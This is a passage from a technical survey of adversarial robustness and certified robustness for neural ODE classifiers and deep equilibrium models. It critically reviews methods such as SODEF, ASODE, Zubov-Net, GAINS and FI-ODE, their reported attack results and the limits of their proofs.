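Kang and colleagues also ran a transfer attack, in which CIFAR-10 images made on a different network reduced SODEF's accuracy to 34%, much lower than under the direct PGD attack. The direct attack therefore failed on some images that other perturbations could cause SODEF to misclassify. The re-test described earlier also suggests masking, since longer attacks lowered SODEF's accuracy by about 9 points and a gradient-free attack lowered it further. On a linear variant of the model, described in the supplement, the direct attack was stronger than the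 transfer attack, so the masking may depend on the form of the vector field.

Training a flow to shrink differences between its inputs can also shrink the gradient that an attacker relies on. The attacker can avoid this problem by replacing the ODE with the identity map in the backward pass. This is a good approximation for SODEF because its flow barely moves clean features. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the same substitution against defences that return an image close to their input.

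Developers can also attach SODEF to a network that already withstands attacks. Kang and colleagues' code page covers two such networks, one trained with TRADES and one that Rebuffi and colleagues published in 2021. AutoAttack results for these combinations include the robustness of the base network, so only the gain over that network is evidence for SODEF. An obvious further test is to run the combined network on adversarial images made against the base network alone. RobustBench accepts adaptive evaluations in addition to its standard attacks, and these would include such a test.

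*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2025) applies the idea to detecting images from outside the training classes. Its method separates the equilibria of familiar and unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar ones, the paper reports that detection performance under attack rose from 37.8% to 80.1%.

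### ASODE: moving the differential equation to the image

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks via Neural Dynamic System* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2022) raises several objections to SODEF, one of which is that Lyapunov stability only keeps a perturbation from growing. For example, every state of $dx/dt = 0$ is Lyapunov stable, but a perturbed state never returns. This is true of Lyapunov stability in general, but the objection doesn't apply to SODEF. SODEF's eigenvalue condition requires strictly negative real parts, which makes the equilibria asymptotically stable, and the Jacobian of $dx/dt = 0$ fails that condition.

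Their objection about the feature extractor is stronger. SODEF stabilises whatever features the extractor produces, so if these are misleading, the flow preserves the error and perturbed states converge to the wrong features too.

Li and colleagues' method, ASODE, therefore applies the differential equation to the image itself. The flow acts as a denoiser that should return a perturbed image to its clean version, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. They first train the flow for 50 epochs on clean images and random samples around them, with the clean image as the target in both cases. They then freeze the flow and train the classifier for 100 epochs.

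Li and colleagues also let the vector field depend on time, because they consider SODEF's autonomous equation a special case. The example of the alternating Jacobians showed that negative eigenvalues at every moment do not guarantee decay when the field changes quickly, so they use a theorem for slowly varying systems. Freezing the field at any moment gives an autonomous system. If all these frozen systems are exponentially stable with the same constants and the real field changes slowly enough, the real system is exponentially stable too. The theorem requires the field's rate of change over time at a state $z$ to be at most a small multiple of $\|z - x^*\|$, the distance from $z$ to the equilibrium $x^*$.

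The loss only partly enforces these conditions. It divides the rate of change by the length of the state instead of the state's distance from the equilibrium. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 30, while a perturbation of 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74, so the loss allows changes at least 17 times faster than the theorem allows at that distance. The loss as printed also rewards large diagonal entries in the Jacobian, whether positive or negative. A positive diagonal would satisfy that penalty while making perturbations grow, although the denoising term works against it.

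More seriously, the main theorem rests on two incompatible assumptions. It assumes that every clean image is an asymptotically stable equilibrium, but Li and colleagues also define the clean images so that each one has a small ball of other clean images around it. If every image in the ball is an equilibrium, none of them moves, so none can converge to the image at the centre, as asymptotic stability requires. The theorem therefore cannot apply to the set of images they describe. In practice, training imposes the conditions on only a finite number of images, so this contradiction does not arise.

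The table gives the accuracies that Li and colleagues report. "No ODE" is their classifier without the denoising flow.

| | No ODE | Neural ODE | TisODE | SODEF | ASODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.45% | 99.40% | 99.41% | 99.44% | 99.44% |
| MNIST, FGSM 0.3 | 9.87% | 29.51% | 36.82% | 63.36% | 65.13% |
| MNIST, PGD 0.3 | 0.36% | 1.68% | 1.78% | 45.25% | 46.85% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 95.20% | 94.76% | 95.12% | 95.00% | 95.16% |
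| CIFAR-10, FGSM 0.031 | 47.54% | 45.12% | 43.37% | 68.05% | 69.94% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD 0.031 | 3.18% | 3.50% | 3.82% | 55.59% | 57.35% |

TisODE's advantage over the ordinary neural ODE almost disappears here under PGD. ASODE leads SODEF by less than 2 points in every row, and even this comparison is probably not like for like. The SODEF figures match those of Kang and colleagues to the second decimal, although the two papers use different CIFAR-10 budgets. Li and colleagues say they re-implemented the earlier methods, but a new training run under a different budget would be very unlikely to produce the same figures.

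The results also do not show whether the time-dependent field helps, which would require a comparison with an autonomous denoiser trained the same way. All the reported attacks are FGSM or PGD. ASODE should return clean images almost unchanged, so an attack that skips the flow in the backward pass is again a natural test.

### Fixed-time stability and the mismatch with decision regions

Convergence as time goes to infinity is of limited use when the readout acts at time $T$. FxTS-Net (2025) therefore trains for fixed-time stability, where every trajectory in the region settles before a deadline that does not depend on its starting point. Let $V$ measure the distance to the target. A standard sufficient condition is

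$$\frac{dV}{dt} \le -aV^p - bV^q, \qquad 0 < p < 1 < q,$$

with positive $a$ and $b$. The term with $q$ brings distant states close quickly, and the term with $p$ finishes the approach in finite time. For example, in $dx/dt = -x^{1/3} - x^3$, every starting point reaches 0 by time 1.67, however far away it is. A network with a Lipschitz vector field can only approximate this, because its trajectories never merge. A deadline also says nothing about which states belong to the region or whether the region matches the class.

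Luo, Zou and Huang, in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, consider the mismatch between basins of attraction and decision regions the common weakness of the earlier methods. In all these methods a separate readout determines the decision regions, so they need not coincide with the basins. FxTS-Net and LyaNet, which trains for exponential convergence, impose stability on regions chosen in advance. Methods that make the whole state space converge to one equilibrium pull the classes together. SODEF and ASODE build a basin around each clean image, but a classifier needs one for each class.

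The mismatch matters most when the readout acts early. In the earlier example of the bistable equation, the readout threshold is 0.5 and the edge of the basin is at 0. The decision boundary is almost at that edge when $T = 5$, but at a starting value of 0.21 when $T = 1$. A start at 0.1 then lies in the basin of 1 but receives the other class. Better convergence to the right equilibrium would not help an input that the readout labels before its trajectory gets there.

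### Zubov's equation

The remedy that Luo and colleagues propose, Zubov-Net, uses one function per class to describe the basin and to classify. For an equilibrium $c$, they look for a function $W$ between 0 and 1 that is 0 at $c$, rises towards 1 at the edge of the basin, and obeys Zubov's equation along every trajectory:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\Phi(x)\,(1 - W(x)).$$

Here $\Phi$ is any continuous function that is zero at $c$ and positive elsewhere. By Zubov's theorem, the states with $W < 1$ are exactly the basin of $c$. An ordinary Lyapunov function, which only has to decrease along trajectories, usually identifies just part of the basin.

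The bistable equation has a simple solution. Take $c = 1$ and let $\Phi(x) = (x-1)^2$, the squared distance to the equilibrium, which is also the choice in Zubov-Net. Then

$$W(x) = \left(\frac{1-x}{1+x}\right)^2$$

for positive $x$. It is 0 at 1 and reaches 1 at 0, the true edge of the basin. Along the trajectory from 0.05, $W$ falls from 0.82 to about 0.00002 by time 5. At a start of 0.5 it is only 0.11. Unlike the end states, which are almost the same for these two starts, the initial values of $W$ show which one is in more danger.

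The function also yields a certified radius. If $K$ and $L_W$ are the Lipschitz constants of the extractor and of $W$, no image perturbation smaller than

$$r = \frac{1 - W(x(0))}{K L_W}$$

can take the initial state out of the basin. In the example, $W$ never changes faster than 4 per unit, and we can take $K = 1$. The radii are then 0.045 for a start at 0.05 and 0.22 for a start at 0.5. The true distances are 0.05 and 0.5, while the bound from the logarithmic norm gave 0.0067 for both. A correct $W$ can therefore provide much more information than a single worst-case growth rate.

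Finding a correct $W$ for a network is the hard part. Zubov-Net sets $W = 1 - e^{-V}$, where $V$ is the output of a network plus a multiple of the squared distance to $c$. Because $V$ is always finite, $W$ is always below 1, so the region $W < 1$ is the whole state space for every class. Zubov's equation then cannot hold everywhere. At the equilibrium of another class, the state does not move, so $dW/dt$ is zero, but the right-hand side of the equation is negative. The error there can be small if $V$ is large enough, but it cannot be zero. The paper's formula for the certified radius assumes zero error at every state, so it does not certify the trained models.

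### The three losses

The consistency loss measures how far the vector field is from satisfying Zubov's equation. For class $i$ and state $x$, it is

$$\big(\nabla W_i(x)\cdot f(x) + \Phi_i(x)\,(1 - W_i(x))\big)^2.$$

The theory requires the largest value of the loss over the whole region. Training instead evaluates it at points on each image's trajectory, then takes five gradient steps from each point to look for larger violations nearby.

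The classification loss uses the values of $W$ at the end state. The probability of class $i$ is proportional to $1/W_i - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a constant below 1, so the model predicts the class with the smallest $W$. Minimising the loss drives $W$ towards 0 for the correct class and towards 1 for the others. Training also uses a linear readout with its own cross-entropy loss, which helps before the $W$ functions can separate the classes. The final prediction does not use this readout, but its rows serve as the equilibria, and Luo and colleagues spread them apart as Kang and colleagues did.

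The separation loss moves the regions of different classes away from each other. An algorithm searches outwards from the equilibrium of class $i$ in many directions until $W_i$ reaches a chosen level. At these boundary points, the loss increases the $W$ values of all other classes.

Every $V$ is convex, so its level sets enclose convex regions. This simplifies the boundary search but excludes basins with winding shapes. To justify the choice, Luo and colleagues prove that random points become easier to separate by convex sets as the dimension grows. But at the size of CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images of one class and 45,000 of the others in 512 dimensions, their bound guarantees a separation probability of only about $10^{-33{,}000}$. Convex regions may still work, because real features are not random and the extractor can learn to make them separable.

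### Results and attacks

All the models in the comparison use a ResNet-18 feature extractor. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under two of the five main attacks at a budget of 8/255. Jitter is an iterative attack that rescales the class scores before computing its loss, which helps when a very confident model gives almost no gradient.

| Data and attack | ResNet-18 | Neural ODE | SODEF | FxTS-Net | Zubov-Net |
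|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, clean | 97.0% | 97.1% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| SVHN, PGD | 69.9% | 70.5% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| SVHN, Jitter | 58.4% | 59.2% | 60.9% | 63.5% | 67.4% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 91.1% | 91.5% | 90.2% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 52.5% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Jitter | 18.3% | 18.3% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 44.9% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 70.4% | 70.8% | 70.4% | 70.2% | 71.5% |
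| CIFAR-100, PGD | 21.5% | 21.0% | 21.3% | 20.7% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100, Jitter | 7.4% | 7.0% | 7.8% | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, clean | 51.4% | 52.2% | 53.0% | 49.4% | 53.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PGD | 12.4% | 11.9% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 13.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Jitter | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 7.2% |

Zubov-Net has the highest accuracy in every row except clean CIFAR-10, where it is 0.2 points behind the ordinary neural ODE. Its lead under PGD nearly disappears on the datasets with 100 and 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy is 56.8% under FGSM but 44.9% under Jitter, so its robust accuracy is at most 44.9%.

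The PGD figures are not credible measures of robustness. An undefended ResNet-18 keeps 52.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, whereas PGD succeeded on every image against Carrara and colleagues' residual network at a slightly smaller budget. Doubling the budget to 16/255 lowers the ResNet-18's accuracy by only half a point and Zubov-Net's by 0.6. At least part of the problem lies in the attack, because the ResNet-18 has no ODE solver that could mask gradients. Very confident predictions could explain why PGD fails on the ResNet-18 and Jitter succeeds. Gradient masking may also affect the neural ODEs' figures, since they use an adaptive solver, Dopri5, with a tolerance of 0.1 in training and 0.001 in validation, and Huang and colleagues found masking in this kind of setting.

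Luo and colleagues also ran stronger tests on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, twice the usual perturbation budget. Zubov-Net's accuracy was 59.4% under PGD, 24.9% under Square (the random search in AutoAttack), 23.1% under a transfer attack, and 6.8% under the full AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, LyaNet's accuracy was 4.3% and that of the method with a single global equilibrium was 3.3%. Shaping the basins without adversarial training left all three models with little robustness at this budget.

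Zubov-Net also did best under random corruptions. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight corruption types, was 78.6%, compared with 77.5% for SODEF and 74.4% for the ordinary neural ODE.

An ablation shows that most of the gain over the ordinary neural ODE comes from replacing the readout, not from aligning the basins. With only the classification losses, the new classifier scores 52.5% under FGSM at 8/255 and 42.9% under Jitter, compared with 41.0% and 18.3% for the ordinary neural ODE. Adding the consistency and separation losses raises the results to 56.8% and 44.9%. The new readout therefore accounts for about three quarters of the improvement under FGSM and more than nine tenths under Jitter.

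Stronger attraction did not help either. In a version without the separation loss, Luo and colleagues replaced Zubov's equation with an inequality that lets $W$ fall faster than the equation does. The average rate of decrease doubled, but clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.8%, and accuracy also fell under all ten corruptions and attacks in the ablation. The drop under PGD was only 0.7 points, so confirming it would require repeating the comparison over several training runs.

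Zubov-Net can also be trained adversarially. Combined with TRADES, it had 25.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255, compared with 25.1% for the best of the three conventional adversarially trained networks.

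## Proofs of robustness for trained networks

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A robustness proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's prediction for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof succeeds. True robust accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

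The upper bound on robust accuracy from attacks and the lower bound from certification can be far apart. Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, trained neural ODEs adversarially on MNIST and measured 95.4% accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1. Their certifier proved none of the images robust, though its bounds may be too loose. A model trained to be certifiable had 91.5% accuracy under attack and 89.0% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures.

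The margin-based radius from the logarithmic norm is also a certificate, but it uses the same worst-case growth rate for every image. The methods below analyze the dynamics in more detail.

### Propagating sets of states through the solver

The simplest certifier replaces every number in the computation with an interval that contains all its possible values. A pixel of 0.5 that can change by up to 0.1 becomes the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, and each layer turns its input intervals into output intervals. The proof succeeds if the final intervals guarantee that the correct class scores higher than every other class.

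Intervals quickly become too wide. For example, an Euler step of size 0.5 for $dx/dt = -x$ computes $x - 0.5x$. If $x$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated and gives a range of 0.35 to 0.65, while the true range is 0.45 to 0.55. Linear bounds avoid this error by expressing each quantity in terms of earlier ones and substituting back to the input. Here, $x - 0.5x$ is simplified to $0.5x$ before the range of $x$ is used. Linear bounds still have to approximate a ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, when its input can have either sign. For inputs between −1 and 1, the upper bound is the line $(x+1)/2$, which is 0.5 too high at 0.

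Adaptive solvers add another difficulty because their step sizes depend on the state. A set of initial states therefore gives a continuous range of possible step sizes, then a continuous range of start times for the next step, and so on. The certifier would have to follow infinitely many sequences of steps.

Zeqiri and colleagues restrict the solver to doubling, keeping or halving its step. With $\delta$ as the estimated error divided by the tolerance, and $p$ as the order of the solver, the rule is

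$$h \leftarrow \begin{cases} 2h & \text{if } \delta \le 2^{-p},\\ h & \text{if } 2^{-p} < \delta \le 1,\\ h/2 \text{, and repeat the step} & \text{if } \delta > 1. \end{cases}$$

The initial step size is an average from training, so it does not depend on the image. The restricted and ordinary solvers did not differ measurably in clean accuracy or in accuracy under PGD.

There are now finitely many sequences of steps, but their number still grows exponentially with $T$. When the error estimate could fall on either side of 1, the certifier, called GAINS, follows both outcomes. For example, if $T = 1$ and the first step is 1/2, accepting the step leads to time 1/2, and rejecting it leads back to time 0 with a step of 1/4. When two sequences reach the same time with the same step size, GAINS merges them by widening the interval there to cover both. With $T = 1$ and the minimum step of 0.02 used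 in the experiments, at most about 280 combinations of time and step size are possible. After merging, the number of solver steps to analyse grows roughly as $T^2\log^2 T$.

Merging linear bounds takes more work, because the larger of two linear functions is not linear. GAINS writes the maximum of $u_1$ and $u_2$ as $u_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2 - u_1)$ and applies the ReLU approximation again. An alternative based on linear programming took about 100,000 times as long.

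Training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, using a few sampled paths at each step to save time. Each pair in the table gives accuracy under PGD, then certified accuracy, both measured on the first 1,000 test images and averaged over three training runs.

| Data and training | Clean | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.15 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.8% | 23.2% / 0% | 2.5% / 0% | 0.3% / 0% |
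| MNIST, adversarial at 0.11 | 99.2% | 95.4% / 0% | 88.3% / 0% | 59.4% / 0% |
| MNIST, GAINS at 0.11 | 95.5% | 91.5% / 89.0% | 84.0% / 47.2% | 21.4% / 0.2% |
| MNIST, GAINS at 0.22 | 91.8% | 88.5% / 86.8% | 86.8% / 83.7% | 84.5% / 79.7% |
| FashionMNIST, ordinary | 88.6% | 0.1% / 0% | 0% / 0% | – |
| FashionMNIST, adversarial at 0.11 | 80.9% | 70.2% / 0% | 47.1% / 0% | – |
| FashionMNIST, GAINS at 0.11 | 75.1% | 65.7% / 62.5% | 21.1% / 13.3% | – |
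| FashionMNIST, GAINS at 0.16 | 71.5% | 64.0% / 61.2% | 60.1% / 55.0% | – |

At a budget of 0.2 on MNIST, the GAINS model trained at 0.22 has a certified accuracy of 79.7%, while the adversarially trained model scores 59.4% under PGD and a pretrained TisODE scores 55.5%. No stronger attack can reverse that order on these images, although the adversarially trained model was trained on perturbations only up to 0.11. At a budget of 0.1, the order of the GAINS and adversarially trained models is still unknown. Training for certification also lowers clean accuracy from 99.2% to 91.8%.

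On CIFAR-10, the certified budget is only 0.001. Clean accuracy there is 60.8%, accuracy under PGD 57.6% and certified accuracy 57.1%.

The proof covers the two convolutional layers before the flow, the restricted solver and the readout, but not the exact solution or the same weights run with an ordinary adaptive solver. An attack aimed only at the step sizes, with a budget of 0.1, changed the sequence of steps for 99.3% of images in the adversarially trained MNIST model and 73.4% in the GAINS model trained at 0.11. A proof that assumed the solver takes the same steps as on the clean image would not cover these cases. Zeqiri and colleagues ran everything on a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card but give no certification time per image.

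### Reachable sets of the continuous equation

Other certifiers bound the exact solutions of the ODE rather than the solver's output. The reachable set at time $T$ contains every state reachable from a given set of initial states. In one dimension it is easy to find, because trajectories cannot pass one another. In the bistable equation $dx/dt = x - x^3$, trajectories that start between 0.04 and 0.06 end between 0.986 and 0.994 at $T = 5$, so no shift of up to 0.01 can change the class of an initial state at 0.05.

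In higher dimensions, the certifier has to enclose the reachable set in a shape that a computer can store, and the choice of shape matters. If the flow rotates a square by 45 degrees and the certifier encloses the result in an upright square, the sides grow by a factor of 1.41. Eight such steps complete one turn and enlarge the sides 16-fold, although the true set has returned to its original size. Zonotopes avoid this growth. A zonotope consists of all points

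$$c + a_1 g_1 + \dots + a_k g_k, \qquad -1 \le a_i \le 1,$$

where $c$ is the centre and the $g_i$ are fixed vectors. A linear map turns a zonotope into another zonotope exactly. For a nonlinear vector field, the certifier can move the zonotope with a linear approximation over a short time and then enlarge it to cover the approximation error.

Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, combined these methods in a tool called NNVODE. It passes a set of inputs through the layers in order, using zonotopes or their polynomial generalisation for nonlinear ODE blocks and star sets for linear blocks and conventional layers. The computed set contains every possible output but may also contain outputs that no input produces. The tool supports convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers, so the proof can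 include the feature extractor. The tests included MNIST classifiers, with a two-hour limit for computing each reachable set.

High-dimensional nonlinear dynamics remain difficult for this approach. According to Zeqiri and colleagues, the nonlinear ODEs that NNVODE analysed had fewer than ten dimensions, and all the larger ones were linear. The flow of a linear equation $dx/dt = Ax + b$ is a linear map plus a constant, so a linear ODE block adds no more to a classifier than an ordinary linear layer.

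Stochastic Lagrangian reachability and its successor, GoTube, start from sampled trajectories instead. According to *TubeDAgger* (2025), which uses GoTube to bound the states that a learned controller visits, the method estimates local Lipschitz constants statistically and uses them to place a cap around each sample. Together, the caps form a tube that contains the trajectories with a stated probability. This probability is over the random sampling, so with a 95% guarantee, up to one run in 20 may produce a tube that some trajectory leaves. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues therefore do not count the result as a formal guarantee. Zeqiri and colleagues add that the original method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, which rules it out for their 512-dimensional states.

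A reachable set for the exact equation may not contain the solver's output. Enlarging the set by a bound on the solver's error at time $T$ ensures that it does. The solver's tolerance is not such a bound, because it applies to each step separately. In the bistable example, the error would have to exceed 0.98 to change the class.

### Regions that trajectories cannot leave

A proof does not need to follow trajectories if it shows that they stay in the region of the correct class. Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022) laid the groundwork for such proofs in *LyaNet*, with an architecture in which the initial state is the same for every image and the image $u$ enters the vector field, $dx/dt = f(x, u, t)$. A perturbation of the image therefore changes the velocity throughout the trajectory but not the initial state.

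LyaNet measures progress by the classification loss itself. Let $V(x)$ be the cross-entropy loss that the readout would give at state $x$ for the correct class. Training penalises violations of the Lyapunov condition

$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x, u, t) \le -\kappa V(x),$$

under which the loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-\kappa t}$. Now suppose that an image perturbation with $\ell_\infty$ size $\varepsilon$ can raise the rate of change of $V$ by at most $L\varepsilon$. The loss then satisfies $dV/dt \le -\kappa V + L\varepsilon$, and at $T = 1$

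$$V(x(1)) \le e^{-\kappa}V(x(0)) + \frac{L\varepsilon}{\kappa}\left(1 - e^{-\kappa}\right).$$

A cross-entropy loss below $\ln 2$ means the correct class has a probability above one half, so the prediction is safe whenever the right-hand side stays below $\ln 2$. With ten classes, an initial state that gives them equal probability, and $\kappa = 2$, this condition holds at the usual budget of 8/255 only if $L$ is below about 28.

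The theorem requires the condition to hold at all states, but training checks it only at sampled points, so LyaNet's published robustness figures are accuracies measured under attack. Under PGD at 8/255, accuracy rose from 24.3% for the ordinary neural ODE to 41.0% for LyaNet on CIFAR-10, and from 22.1% to 53.7% on FashionMNIST. Clean accuracy rose by about one percentage point on each dataset. Under attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.498, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by less than one point.

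Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *FI-ODE*, a different group from the one behind SONet, supplied the missing check. Their state $x$ is a list of class probabilities that starts with equal values. A final operation in the vector field replaces each proposed velocity with the nearest one that keeps the probabilities non-negative and their sum at 1. For the correct class $y$, define

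$$V_y(x) = 1 - \Big(x_y - \max_{i \ne y} x_i\Big).$$

$V_y$ is below 1 where class $y$ has the highest probability and equals 1 where it ties with the runner-up. A trajectory can leave the correct region only by crossing this tie boundary, so it is enough to show that every velocity on the boundary points inwards. The region is then forward invariant, meaning that trajectories that start in it stay in it. To allow for image perturbations up to an $\ell_2$ length $\varepsilon$, the inward speed needs a margin:

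$$\nabla V_y(x)\cdot f(x, u) \le -\varepsilon\, L_V L_f \quad \text{for all } x \text{ on the boundary}.$$

Here $L_V = \sqrt2$ is the Lipschitz constant of $V_y$, and $L_f$ bounds how strongly the image affects the velocity. Orthogonal layers keep $L_f$ at 1, so for $\varepsilon = 0.141$, $V_y$ must fall at a rate of at least 0.2 everywhere on the boundary.

The certifier first tests a grid of boundary points whose coordinates are multiples of $1/N$. Every boundary point lies within $1/N$ of a grid point in each coordinate, so with ten classes and $N = 40$, the Euclidean distance to the nearest grid point is at most 0.079. If the Lipschitz constant with respect to the state is also 1, the rate can change by at most 0.11 over that distance, so a rate of −0.31 at every grid point proves that the condition also holds between grid points. With $N = 20$, the rate at every grid point would have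 to be −0.42.

This explains why the results depend on the grid. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 0% at $N = 20$, 27.40% at $N = 30$ and 33.46% at $N = 40$, where the grid has 41 million points. Replacing the Lipschitz estimate with CROWN, a method based on linear bounds, raised certified accuracy to 42.27%. The CROWN figure is also safer, because CROWN and the separate interval bounds for this operation do not rely on the assumed Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the state. That constant can be too small, since the lowest velocity allowed for a class changes with the class's probability at a slope of about 2.

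Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues report times of 2.8 seconds for the Lipschitz method at $N = 40$ and 240 seconds for CROWN, on an RTX A6000 card. They don't say whether these times are per image. If they are, certifying all 10,000 test images with CROWN would take about four weeks on one card.

| Data and training | $\ell_2$ radius | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FI-ODE | 0.1 | 99.35% | 99.09% | 95.75% |
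| MNIST, FI-ODE | 0.2 | 99.35% | 98.83% | 81.65% |
| CIFAR-10, FI-ODE | 0.141 | 78.34% | 67.45% | 42.27% |
| CIFAR-10, LyaNet with limited Lipschitz constant | 0.141 | 73.15% | 64.87% | 41.43% |
| CIFAR-10, LyaNet with FI-ODE's sampling | 0.141 | 82.83% | 74.81% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, no Lyapunov training | 0.141 | 69.05% | 56.94% | 16.81% |

The CIFAR-10 model that best withstands AutoAttack has no certified images, because nothing limits its Lipschitz constant. FI-ODE's sampling concentrates training on the region required for the proof. Adding this sampling to the model with a limited Lipschitz constant raises clean accuracy by 5 points but certified accuracy by less than 1.

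### Which computation the proof covers

FI-ODE's proof covers all the layers that process the image, since they are part of the vector field. But the proof is about the exact equation, and a coarse solver can jump across a boundary that the exact flow never crosses, just as a single residual layer can map every $x$ to $-x$.

Software details can also keep a proof from applying to the classifier in use. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for defining and verifying networks in the proof language Lean, warns that a certificate for the wrong padding convention or batch axis applies to a different computation from the intended one. For a neural ODE, the intended computation includes the solver and its settings. Rounding errors in the certifier can also make its conclusions wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) rules this out by verifying the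 certifier's code, though only for dense ReLU networks.

### Certified budgets and attack budgets

On MNIST, GAINS certifies budgets up to 0.2, two thirds of the 0.3 common in attack tests. Its CIFAR-10 budget of 0.001 is 31 times smaller than 8/255 and equals about a quarter of one brightness level, a smaller change than an 8-bit image file can store. FI-ODE's Euclidean radius of 0.141 on CIFAR-10 covers a change of about 0.65 brightness levels in every pixel value at once. An attack at 8/255 can reach a Euclidean length of 1.74, about 12 times that radius.

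GAINS bounds the change to each pixel, while FI-ODE bounds the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.2 changes no pixel by more than 0.2, so a GAINS certificate at radius 0.2 covers everything an FI-ODE certificate at 0.2 does. It also covers many larger perturbations, some with Euclidean lengths up to 5.6 on MNIST. The certified accuracies at radius 0.2 are still close, 79.7% for GAINS and 81.65% for FI-ODE. FI-ODE's advantage is its higher clean accuracy, 99.35% against 91.8%.

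## Stability and robustness in other kinds of network

FI-ODE starts from the same state for every image and feeds the image into the velocity. Deep equilibrium models, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019, also feed the input into every step, but they have no end time. Their output is a state that further updates leave unchanged. If stable inference made classifiers robust in general, these models should be robust too.

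### One fixed point for each input

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) has a single layer $f$ that takes the current state $x$ and the input $u$. Repeating the layer gives $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u)$, usually from $x_0 = 0$, and a readout turns the fixed point

$$x^* = f(x^*, u)$$

into class scores. In practice a root-finding algorithm, such as Broyden's method or Anderson acceleration, looks for the fixed point directly.

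For a layer of the form $\sigma(Wx + Gu + b)$, the fixed point is also an equilibrium of a neural ODE, as Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, point out:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \sigma(Wx + Gu + b).$$

The input stays in this equation at all times, so contraction erases only the initial state, which contains no information about the image. For example, in $dx/dt = -x + u$, every trajectory converges to $x = u$, so the inputs 1 and 2 keep different outputs however long the system runs. An autonomous neural ODE receives the input only as its initial state, so if it contracts, it gradually loses information about the input.

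A general DEQ may have several fixed points or none. The layer $\tanh(2x + u)$ has three at $u = 0$, at 0 and about ±0.96. Iterating from $x = 0$ converges to about 0.96 for an input of $u = 0.01$ and about −0.96 for $u = -0.01$. The bistable equation is sensitive in the same way, but here the attacker's change to the input affects the state at every step instead of only once. The layer $\tanh(0.5x + u)$ has only one fixed point for each input, and the same two inputs give about 0.02 and −0.02.

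Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, guarantee exactly one fixed point by requiring

$$d^{\top}(I - W)\,d \ \ge\ m\,\|d\|^2 \quad \text{for all } d,$$

with some margin $m > 0$. In terms of the logarithmic norm, this means $\mu(W) \le 1 - m$. They build the condition into the weights by writing

$$W = (1-m)I - A^{\top}A + B - B^{\top},$$

so training can choose any matrices $A$ and $B$ without breaking it.

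The same condition limits how far the fixed point moves when the input changes. Let two inputs differ by $\Delta u$ and their fixed points by $\Delta x$. If the slopes of $\sigma$ lie between 0 and 1, then

$$\|\Delta x\|^2 \le \Delta x^{\top}(W\Delta x + G\Delta u) \le (1-m)\|\Delta x\|^2 + \|\Delta x\|\,\|G\|\,\|\Delta u\|,$$

and therefore $\|\Delta x\| \le \|G\|\,\|\Delta u\|/m$. In the example with $\tanh(0.5x + u)$, $m$ is 0.5 and the fixed point moves at most twice as far as the input.

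A unique fixed point can still be very sensitive to the input. The layer $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.99x + u)$ has exactly one fixed point for each input $u$, but $m$ is only 0.01, and while $u$ is positive, any change to it moves the fixed point 100 times as far. *Positive concave deep equilibrium models* (2024) describes a class of layers that can have a unique fixed point even when their Lipschitz constant exceeds 1, so uniqueness does not require the layer to shrink differences between states.

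Repeating a layer does not always lead to its fixed point. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(-5x + 1)$, the fixed point is 1/6, but repeating the layer from 0 alternates forever between 0 and 1. Winston and Kolter therefore use solvers with guaranteed convergence. One damps each update, much as a smaller Euler step would, and reaches 1/6 with a damping parameter of 0.1. Another, Peaceman–Rachford splitting, converges for any positive parameter but has to invert a matrix that contains $W$.

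Two papers from 2026 extend this line of work. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* limits how strongly the layer responds to its own state, which guarantees convergence and speeds it up. If that response has Lipschitz constant $k < 1$ and the response to the input has constant $L_u$, an input change $\Delta u$ moves the fixed point by at most $L_u\|\Delta u\|/(1-k)$. Faster convergence therefore helps against attacks only if $L_u$ also stays small. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* considers rounded weights instead of altered inputs. The monotone condition still holds after any change to $W$ with a spectral norm below the margin $m$.

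### A small bound helps more than a unique fixed point

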